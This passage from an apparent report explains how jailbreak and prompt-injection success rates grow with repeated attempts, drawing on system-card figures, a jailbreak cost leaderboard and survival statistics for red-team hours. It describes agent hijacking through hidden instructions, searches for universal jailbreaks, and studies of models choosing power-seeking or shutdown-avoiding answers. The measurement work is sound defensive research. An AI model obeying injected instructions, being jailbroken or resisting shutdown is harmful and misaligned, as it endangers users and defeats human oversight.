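SABER's power law has a fixed exponent, but Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the real exponent changes as tries accumulate. The argument uses a trap model, which physicists developed to describe a system that stays stuck until random motion carries it over a barrier. In Biroli's version, each goal has a fixed barrier, each altered prompt adds a random one, and p falls exponentially with their combined height. The logarithm of p then roughly follows a bell curve across goals. This leaves far fewer goals with an extremely small p than a Beta distribution would, so the unbreached share shrinks faster and faster.

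Biroli tested this on 400 harmful requests and several open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For one model, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at 2 tries to more than 2 after several hundred. Ten times as many tries would reduce the unbreached share by about 20% at an exponent of 0.1 and by 99% at an exponent of 2.

For two of the models, Biroli used up to 100 altered prompts per goal to forecast the share of goals that would remain unbreached after 10,000. The Beta model's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other, compared with about 1.2 for the trap model. On the smaller of the two, both methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. These results are consistent with SABER's small errors because the two studies measure error differently. If 1% of goals are unbreached, a forecast of 2% is wrong by a factor of two but by only one percentage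 point. The Beta model is accurate enough for a developer who wants to know whether an attacker will achieve most of the goals on a list, but the choice of forecasting model matters when estimating how many will remain unbreached.

The individual breach rates are less well supported than the conclusion about the curve's shape. Most of the experiments added noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, instead of changing the characters. The main judge was also unreliable. In a human check of the smaller model's responses, only 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, which was right 79% of the time, and the trap model still forecast better than the Beta model.

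Some researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli attributes this to short lists of goals. Once attackers have achieved every goal except the hardest, the rest of the curve depends on that goal alone, and the curve for a single goal is exponential. With a longer list, the change comes later. The far end of a measured curve may therefore reflect the hardest goal rather than the model as a whole.

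Both the Beta model and the trap model assume that every goal has some chance of a breach, so their curves always approach 100%. That would be wrong if a filter blocked certain requests every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share u of the goals has a p of exactly zero:

ASR@k ≈ (1 − u) × (1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × k^(−a))

If u were 10% in the earlier example, ASR@1000 would be 80% instead of 89%, and the ASR could not exceed 90% with any number of tries.

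Testers can't observe u directly, because a goal with a tiny p looks the same as one with a p of zero. Under the stricter labels, no attempt succeeded on as many as 43 of Biroli's 400 goals, but some may still have a small nonzero p. Hughes and colleagues suggested that Best-of-N might eventually breach any request, but their data can't establish that.

Biroli keeps the unbreached goals in the analysis as censored results. Fitting each goal separately, which requires dropping those with fewer than three breaches, would have raised the estimate of a typical p for Llama 3.1 8B from about 6% to about 13%.

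### Measuring a very small p

Much of the uncertainty about these curves would disappear if testers could measure a very small p directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first did this by brute force, sending 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times each, at temperature 1 and without any jailbreak. For comparison, they drew one greedy response to each request.

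| Model | Goals breached by one greedy response | Goals breached within 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models changed with the number of tries, as Feng and colleagues had found for the ranking of attacks. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 tries.

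An automated judge scored these responses, so some of the breaches may be false alarms. Olmo's result limits how common false alarms could be. If the judge had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, about 63% of Olmo's goals would have appeared breached, but only 18% did.

Angell and colleagues then developed a method that takes less compute, based on importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses much more often. They sample responses from this version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth of a breach. Harmless responses count as zero, and the average over all the responses is an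 unbiased estimate of the original model's p.

With this method, 500 responses are enough to estimate a p of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain a breach only about 5% of the time. The estimates generally agreed with the brute-force results, but that comparison can't confirm values far below one in 10,000, because the brute-force test would usually have found no breaches. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

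This efficiency allowed the researchers to test how much p depends on wording. They had another AI model rewrite each of 309 requests 25 times without changing its meaning or trying to get past the safeguards. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, p was 0.02% in the original wording and 45% in the most successful rewrite. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but chance alone can't explain a difference this large. A developer who measures p precisely for one wording therefore learns little about p for users who phrase the request differently.

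### Forecasting a whole deployment

A released model receives a wide variety of requests, most of them only once. Some will have a much higher p than any request in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how the highest p would rise with the number of requests.

They distinguish between two kinds of risk. One is the highest p among all the requests, which shows how well the best prompt will work. The other is the chance that at least one response will be harmful when the model answers each request once:

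1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one harmful response over many requests can be large even if the chance on each request is tiny. With a million independent requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues start with a few hundred test requests and measure p for each. They convert every p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare events, the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the size of the deployment.

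For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they tested the method on 100,000 AI-written requests for instructions to make it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, which included smaller test sets, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

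Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 responses per request and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right in three cases out of four about whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

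The method also worked for misaligned actions that no attacker had requested. Jones and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives the model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above 50%. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases.

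Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their more direct estimates of p. They randomly split 7,725 rewritten requests into two groups, used the first (30% of the requests) to predict the highest p in the second, and found good agreement. But the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, so the result is stronger evidence for the quality of the estimates than for long-range forecasting.

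Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the deployment's requests come from the same source. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adapts would violate that assumption, and so would users who find new purposes for the model. Also, none of their simulated deployments was more than a thousand times larger than the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to the billions a popular model answers would mean extrapolating by a factor of at least a million.

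## Success rates by number of attempts: Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic measures the success rate at a hundred attempts and publishes it in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models, so readers don't need to forecast it. Most of the figures are for prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attacks that Gray Swan's competition tested. Because the cards give rates for more than one value of k, readers can compare them with the independence formula's predictions.

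### Repeating a hijack 25 times

An earlier government test shows why the number of attempts matters for agents. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published in January 2025 under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, describes attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. An attempt counted as a breach if the agent carried out a malicious instruction it came across while working on a legitimate task.

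The testers chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt each and 80% with 25 attempts.

A fifth of the cases had no breach in 25 tries, which would almost never happen if every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try. A case that survives 25 independent tries probably has a success rate below about 11% per try, so the 57% average must have combined attacks that usually worked with others that rarely did. CAISI also found large differences between the five tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script succeeded often, and could let an attacker carry out almost any other kind of cyberattack. Mass data theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a stray email, though the two count equally in the average.

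Better attacks made more difference than repetition. In a static test on the office tasks, the strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then ran an adaptive test, writing new attacks for this model and using some of the user tasks to develop them and others to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. This version of Sonnet had looked much safer than the previous one against the older attacks, and a reader who saw only the static results would have badly misjudged it.

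### Opus 4.5 and the independence formula

Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The benchmark replays attacks from public competitions against agents that use software tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

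These figures appear to cover more than hidden instructions. Anthropic published one chart for hidden instructions alone and another that also included jailbreaks and attacks typed directly by the user. In the next card, Anthropic put Opus 4.5's rate for hidden instructions alone at 16.5% within 100 attempts, after Gray Swan corrected some grading errors, so the 63% almost certainly comes from the combined chart. A company worried about hidden instructions in web pages needs a different figure from one worried about hostile customers, even for the same model and number of attempts.

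Applying the independence formula to the average overestimates the success rate in every row below. The coding results come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to find prompt injections.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | One attempt | k | Formula's prediction | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, all kinds of attack | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Tool use, all kinds of attack | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
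| Coding, with extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Coding, without extended thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |

The gap between prediction and result comes from differences between goals. For tool use, a simple model in which 63% of the goals have a p of 7.5% and the rest have a p of zero reproduces all three rates. It gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The Beta model fits less well, since a version that matches the first and last rates gives only 28% for ten attempts.

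However, three numbers can't show that the other 37% of goals are safe. If each of those goals had a p of 0.01%, the rate within 100 attempts would barely change, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts would breach about 86% of all goals instead of 63%. ART also uses a fixed collection of attacks, so the curve may level off because the collection has no more attacks that work. A new attack could breach goals that the existing ones didn't.

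In coding, the breaches were even more concentrated. Later cards list 40 coding goals (which Anthropic calls scenarios), and all the 200-attempt percentages in the earlier tables are multiples of one fortieth. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, Opus 4.5 would therefore have had about 24 breaches in 8,000 attempts, all on four goals. The average p on those four was about 3%, ten times the published single-attempt rate. An attacker who refines each attempt should do better than the formula predicts, so results this far below it show how much p varied between goals.

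### Zeros that depended on the attacker

Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had no breaches in another test, in which it operated a computer by reading the screen and clicking as a person would. Anthropic said the model had "fully saturated this benchmark" and promised stronger attacks, which Gray Swan supplied in time for the Opus 4.6 card in February 2026. Against the new version of Shade, 28.0% of attempts breached the unchanged Opus 4.5, and the attacker achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts.

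Opus 4.6, also with extended thinking, had a rate of 17.8% per attempt and the same 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced these to 9.7% and 57.1%. In coding, Opus 4.6 had no breaches in 200 attempts at each goal, with or without safeguards or extended thinking. The contrast between 0% and 78.6% reflects the strength of the attacker as well as the kind of task, because the computer-use test had a new, stronger attacker. Anthropic reports that against the old one, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had no breaches in computer use either. VentureBeat, however, attributed the contrast to moving "that same attack" from coding to a graphical interface.

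A zero over 200 attempts at each of 40 goals supports several different claims:

| Claim | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The average p on these 40 goals, against this attacker | 0.04% |
| p on any one of the goals | 1.5% |
| The share of similar goals that this attacker could breach within 200 attempts | 7.2% |

The first two limits apply the rule of three to 8,000 and 200 attempts. They assume the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because the attacker may send many variations of one idea. The third limit, nearly 200 times the first, counts each of the 40 goals as one observation. It is the most relevant limit for a company whose own tasks aren't among the 40. Making 2,000 attempts at each goal instead of 200 would not lower it, because the sample would still contain only 40 goals.

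These limits do not apply to other attackers. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade for coding, with longer training and more varied attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, reports that this version raised Opus 5's breach rate from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%, and the number of goals breached from 27 to all 40. The table of results for the new version does not include Opus 4.6, so that model's zero applies only to the older version.

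The tests in the later cards are only partly adaptive, though Anthropic calls them adaptive. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan trains the coding attacker on the same 40 goals using earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new models. Training on the exact tasks in the test gives the attacker an advantage that real attackers lack. However, it has not been trained against the model it is attacking, so a new model could do well simply because its weaknesses differ from those of its predecessors.

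### When the ranking changes with k

The stronger computer-use attacker ranks models differently at one attempt and at 200. These are the results without additional safeguards:

| Model | Extended thinking | Breaches per attempt | Goals breached within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | On | 17.8% | 11 of 14 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 19.0% | 13 of 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | Off | 20.0% | 12 of 14 |
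| Opus 4.5 | On | 28.0% | 11 of 14 |
| Opus 4.5 | Off | 35.4% | 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | On | 41.8% | 13 of 14 |

Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking is breached less often than either version of Opus 4.5 on a single attempt, but it is breached on more goals than both within 200 attempts. The difference is only one or two goals, so another set of 14 could easily reverse it. Still, the table does not support choosing Sonnet for its 19.0% single-attempt rate if attackers can keep trying. Extended thinking more than doubled Sonnet's breach rate per attempt without changing the number of goals breached.

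Anthropic published the goals in this table as percentages and labeled the other column "1 attempt". A single try at each of 14 goals could not produce a rate of 17.8%, since two breaches would be 14.3% and three would be 21.4%. The figure must be an average over many attempts, and later cards relabel the column as the share of all attempts that succeed. If an attacker improves over repeated attempts, that average could be higher than its success rate on the first try.

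The 200-attempt column has a different weakness. Each goal had exactly 200 attempts, and one lucky breach is enough to count a goal as breached. In a coding example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5's breach rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts with safeguards, while the number of goals breached rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The extra goals had gone from no breaches in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic's statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.45, so a difference this large would be common if the safeguards had no effect.

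An error by Gray Swan provided another check on how much such counts vary. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported coding breaches on 13 of 40 goals with thinking and 8 of 40 without it. Gray Swan later discovered that the runs labeled "without thinking" had also used it, because thinking is on by default in newer models. The two results therefore came from much the same setup, and much of the difference may be chance.

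### Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and their competitors

By June 2026, ART had become too easy for Claude models. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt against each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, but 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6% respectively within 100 attempts. The single-attempt rates may be identical largely because of rounding, since 0.1% can represent anything between 0.05% and 0.15%. When rates are this low, the 100-attempt figure is useful because it makes the differences between models visible.

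Anthropic then switched to another Gray Swan benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), which covers coding, tool use and computer use, with results for up to 15 attempts. The version in the Opus 5 card has 28 goals and 1,130 attacks, and the one in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 goals and 1,804 attacks.

| Model and version of the benchmark | One attempt | Within 15 | Formula's prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
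| Opus 5, 28 goals | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, 28 goals | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 goals | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Fable 5.1, 37 goals | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5, 37 goals | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5, 37 goals | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Anthropic reports that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. For a single attempt, the ratio is about 15. The ratio falls with more attempts because Sol's breaches are concentrated on the goals it defends less well, where further attempts add little, while Opus 5's success rate still grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Both ratios are correct, but they apply to different kinds of attack. A criminal who sends the same email to a thousand strangers gets roughly one attempt at each, so the single-attempt rate determines the expected number of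 victims. Someone who can keep sending emails to one company's agent is closer to the 15-attempt case.

Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in the older card to 4.8% in the newer one. Gray Swan had added goals and attacks to the benchmark, and the second test also ran with Anthropic's blocking classifiers turned on. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, nearly four-fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same version of the benchmark. Comparing it with the 2.0% in the older card would show a reduction of only half.

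The Fable 5.1 result is based on five breaches in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Anthropic reports one breach in 1,653 runs that a fallback model answered and four in 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Multiplying the combined rate by ten gives 0.7%, Anthropic's published figure for ten attempts, and multiplying it by fifteen gives about 1%. The 1.0% figure therefore seems to have been calculated from these five breaches, rather than by counting attackers who succeeded within 15 tries. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the single-attempt rate would be 0.02% to 0.16%. The top of that range implies a success rate of about 2.5% within 15 attempts, which is still below Opus 5's rate.

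The same arithmetic fails for Fable 5. Its published single-attempt rate is 0.6%, but the card also gives breach rates of 1.13% for runs that fell back to another model and 1.43% for runs that Fable 5 answered directly, and an overall average can't be lower than both. This may be because the 0.6% gives each goal equal weight, while the other two rates pool all the runs, so goals with more attacks count for more. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. A developer that publishes a rate "within k" should also publish the formula, the number of runs per goal and how it averaged the results.

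The attack success rate for Fable 5.1 also varied by kind of task. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded on 4.1% of computer-use goals, 0.3% of coding goals and none of the tool-use goals. The rate for computer use, where the model controls a desktop, was about four times the overall rate.

Two other factors complicate comparisons with other developers' models. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, which leaves out weaknesses peculiar to one. Models that were targets in the competitions also tend to do worse, because people wrote attacks specifically for them. Anthropic flagged Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable for this reason, and the Fable 5.1 card leaves out all such models.

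Gray Swan tested the competitors through the public endpoints that ordinary developers use, which may include extra safeguards. The Claude models had no safeguards designed for prompt injection. If a competitor's endpoint did include them, its model alone would be weaker than its score suggests. On the enlarged benchmark, the best non-Claude model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gaps that large are unlikely to come only from differences in setup, but because the setups differed, it's unclear how much of Claude's advantage comes from the model itself.

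### Safeguards on and off

Anthropic's main safeguard against prompt injection is a set of probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. How much they appear to help depends heavily on k. Anthropic gives these results for the stronger coding attacker, with thinking turned on:

| Model | Attempts breached: no probes | Attempts breached: probes | Goals breached: no probes | Goals breached: probes |
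|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes blocked four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they did not reduce the number of goals breached within 200 attempts. If the breach rate per attempt were the same for every goal, the probes would still raise the average number of attempts until a breach from 1.1 to 5.5, which leaves more time to catch the attacker. Sonnet 5 has the lowest breach rate per attempt without the probes, but Fable 5.1 has the lowest with them.

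Other safeguards can make an agent easier to hijack. When cybersecurity classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which is weaker against prompt injection. In the first Opus 5 coding test, which didn't include this fallback, attackers succeeded in 0.56% of attempts with thinking on. When Anthropic included the fallback, the older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response. The rate for Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks in this test, was about 0.3% both times, so a change in the attacker probably doesn't explain the increase for Opus 5.

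Against the same attacker, Fable 5.1 had a breach rate of 9.26%, and Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. By the rule of three, its own rate on such requests could be as high as 0.8%. The classifiers had removed the most suspicious requests from that group, so the absence of breaches may be weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would handle them. For a customer, the relevant figure is 9.26%, or 2.05% with probes, because those rates measure the combination of models that would answer the customer's requests.

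Some success rates are calculated per attempt, even when the card also states how many attempts the attacker had. For the browser test in the Opus 4.5 card, an attacker had 100 attempts in each web environment, and Anthropic reported a success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. These rates are the share of attacks encountered by the model that succeeded. The share of environments breached at least once in 100 attempts could be much higher. In the next card's version of the test, which allowed ten attempts in each of 389 environments, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded in 6.4% of attempts but breached 18.8% of environments.

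That test also compared two sets of safeguards. Attackers breached Opus 4.6 in one of the 389 environments with the older set and in three with the updated set, a difference too small to show that the update made breaches more likely. Anthropic also found that the updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

In June, attackers hijacked Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 browser environments without safeguards and in 25 with the existing safeguards. Anthropic then developed new safeguards, which reduced the number to zero. The exact 95% upper limit for zero in 129 is 2.3%. Since Anthropic built the new safeguards after seeing these failures and tested them on the same environments, the true rate against new attacks could be higher. According to the Fable 5.1 card, red-teamers created the browser attacks by testing Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks had not been adapted to the safeguards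 that stopped them.

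## Cost and time until a breach: FAR.AI's leaderboard and expert testing hours

Anthropic's system cards fix the number of attempts and report how many goals the attacker achieves. Testers can instead fix the result and report how much money or time it took. Readers can compare that figure with what an attacker could spend in practice, which makes it easier to judge whether a safeguard would deter real attackers.

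### Searching for a reusable jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks models by how much it costs to break them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. The testing did not break GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which the US government had forced offline in June over one reported jailbreak.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All the attacks were static.

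The goals were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the goals in a domain. To save money, the researchers tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack had to work on 4 of 8 goals in a domain, then on 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on 54 of all 72. An attack that works 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing the first round.

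| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs in the table assume an attacker who picks combinations at random. The red-teamer's choices were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok, and 26 times as likely for Gemini. Someone who chose equally well would need to test an average of 1.3 attacks on Grok and 2.2 on Gemini to find one.

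The 75% requirement also excludes attacks that could work for someone willing to retry. An attack that worked 40% of the time on every goal would fail the test, but it would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries.

FAR.AI's announcement overstates one result. It says the $58 attack on Grok drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, an attack counted if it was universal in at least one domain, and most of those found by random search worked in only one. None was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

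### What the dollars measure

FAR.AI got the $58 by dividing the cost of its random search on Grok, at the developer's listed prices, by the 63 jailbreaks it found. The whole search would therefore have cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These figures leave out wages and the work of building the toolkit. FAR.AI accepts that the results compare how hard the models are to break and do not show what an attacker would pay.

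Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and stops after finding it:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

The attacker tries each candidate, which is one combination of techniques, on 8 goals and discards it if it works on fewer than 4. Confirming that a remaining candidate is universal takes 103 attempts, including the first 8. That is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting a 75% attack and a 20% risk of rejecting an 85% one. The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea offer fewer separate chances of success than ten different ideas.

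Suppose each attempt costs 20 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first check and one in twenty is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries 20 candidates, which costs $70 if there is no redundancy. Without the first check, every candidate would take 103 attempts and the total would be $412. In FAR.AI's estimates, skipping the check made the search about 5 to 11 times as expensive.

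By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Cyber is the most expensive domain for both, excluding biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. Yet the announcement lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24. That figure probably comes from the simpler average, which doesn't correct for near-copies. Changing the assumptions changed the dollar amounts a great deal but never the order of the models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

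Even a $581 fee would deter hardly anyone. The risk of being caught, which depends on the number of suspicious requests, might deter more people. A random search across all five domains would send an average of about 600 harmful requests to Grok, or 2,200 to Gemini, in the first round of checks alone. A provider that watches for such patterns could close the account long before the attacker succeeds. But the attacker could switch to a weaker model, as FAR.AI points out, so a high price for Fable 5 protects the public only from harm that the cheaper models can't help with.

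The dollar figure doesn't show how much an attacker gains, either. FAR.AI's judges checked whether answers were relevant and detailed, but not whether they were accurate or would help someone cause harm.

Errors by the automated judge may also have affected which attacks met the 75% requirement. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 24% of real breaches overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, a biology attack that worked every time would score about 67% and fail. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models. It's unlikely to be the full explanation, because ten expert-chosen attacks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3, and a strong attack may produce clearer answers that the judge seldom misses. Grok 4.5 and Gemini also had filters that blocked between 81% and 100% of plain biology requests before the model could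 answer.

### What "held" means

The results for Fable 5 and Sol are censored, so the cost is higher, by an unknown amount, than FAR.AI's search could detect. It could be $15,000 or $1 million, or there may be no such attack among the 100 million combinations.

The lower limit comes from the rule of three. Since none of the 1,000 random attacks was universal, the share of universal jailbreaks in the whole pool is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. An attacker who draws at random would therefore need to try at least 333 candidates on average, which FAR.AI converts into a cost of at least $14,200.

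Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much. But this limit applies to the average attacker, and some will spend less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates succeeded, one attacker in ten would succeed within 35 candidates, at about a tenth of the average cost.

The limit is also $14,200 for both models in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It barely changes when the attacker skips the first check, although skipping it greatly raised the costs for the models that broke. The limit therefore reflects how far FAR.AI searched more than it reflects any one model, and it can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break.

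The limit also doesn't apply to attackers who use other methods. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them against every goal would have cost too much, and it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. Its cheap automated search also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute had found one in six hours that April. The institute's experts, who could learn from failed attempts, had broken Fable 5 within hours too, at least for single exchanges.

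FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. The July results predate Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

### Estimating survival from unfinished tests

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works equally well for red teams.

Suppose ten testers each have up to 20 hours to break a model. Four succeed, after 2, 5, 9 and 14 hours. One leaves at hour 6 without a breach, and the other five use all 20 hours without one. The four successful testers took 7.5 hours on average, but that average leaves out the other six, who worked a combined 106 hours without breaking the model.

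The Kaplan–Meier method includes every tester for as long as they took part. Each time someone finds a breach, it multiplies the running estimate by the fraction of testers still working who did not find one at that point.

| Hour | Event | Testers still working just before | Estimated share of testers without a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Breach | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 5 | Breach | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
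| 6 | One tester leaves | 8 | 80% |
| 9 | Breach | 7 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 14 | Breach | 6 | 69% × 5/6 = 57% |
| 20 | Test ends | 5 | 57% |

An estimated 57% of such testers would still have no breach after 20 hours. Because that is more than half, the estimated median time to a breach is over 20 hours, but the test can't show by how much. The 57% estimate is based on only ten testers, so its standard 95% interval is wide, from about 25% to 89%.

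The method assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stay. If the tester who left at hour 6 had run out of ideas, the true share without a breach is probably higher than 57%. It is probably lower if that tester left to sell a promising attack.

A simpler estimate divides the total effort by the number of breaches. The ten testers found four breaches in 136 hours, or one every 34 hours, which is more than four times the misleading average of 7.5 hours. FAR.AI's $58 figure comes from the same kind of calculation, with dollars instead of hours. The hourly estimate assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a breach, which won't be true if testers improve with practice or try their best ideas first.

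### Opposite verdicts on Anthropic's classifiers

Two tests that Anthropic ran in the months up to February 2025 show how easily a pass/fail verdict can change when breaches are rare. Both tested its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on written rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic deployed these classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Timm and colleagues cite them as an early version of the layered defenses in today's most robust models.

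The first test was a private bounty program. Over about two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. Anthropic then revised the system, which had been refusing too many harmless requests, and put it online for a week as a public demonstration with eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

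The first system had no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours of the bounty program, and the second had one in 3,700 hours of the demonstration. Reported only as verdicts, these results would be a pass and a fail. By the rule of three, zero in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. For the demonstration, the 95% interval runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000. If both systems had a true rate of one per 3,700 hours, the bounty program would still have ended without a universal jailbreak 44% of the time. The revision may have weakened the safeguards, but these results are not enough to show that it did.

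The rate also depends on what counts as success. If getting through every question by any combination of methods is enough, the demonstration had four breaches, or one per 925 hours.

The thousands of testing hours were spread over hundreds of people rather than concentrated in a long effort by one team. Participants averaged about 16 hours each in the bounty program and 11 in the demonstration, so attacks that take a specialist several weeks to develop probably would not have appeared in either test.

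### Hours of expert work

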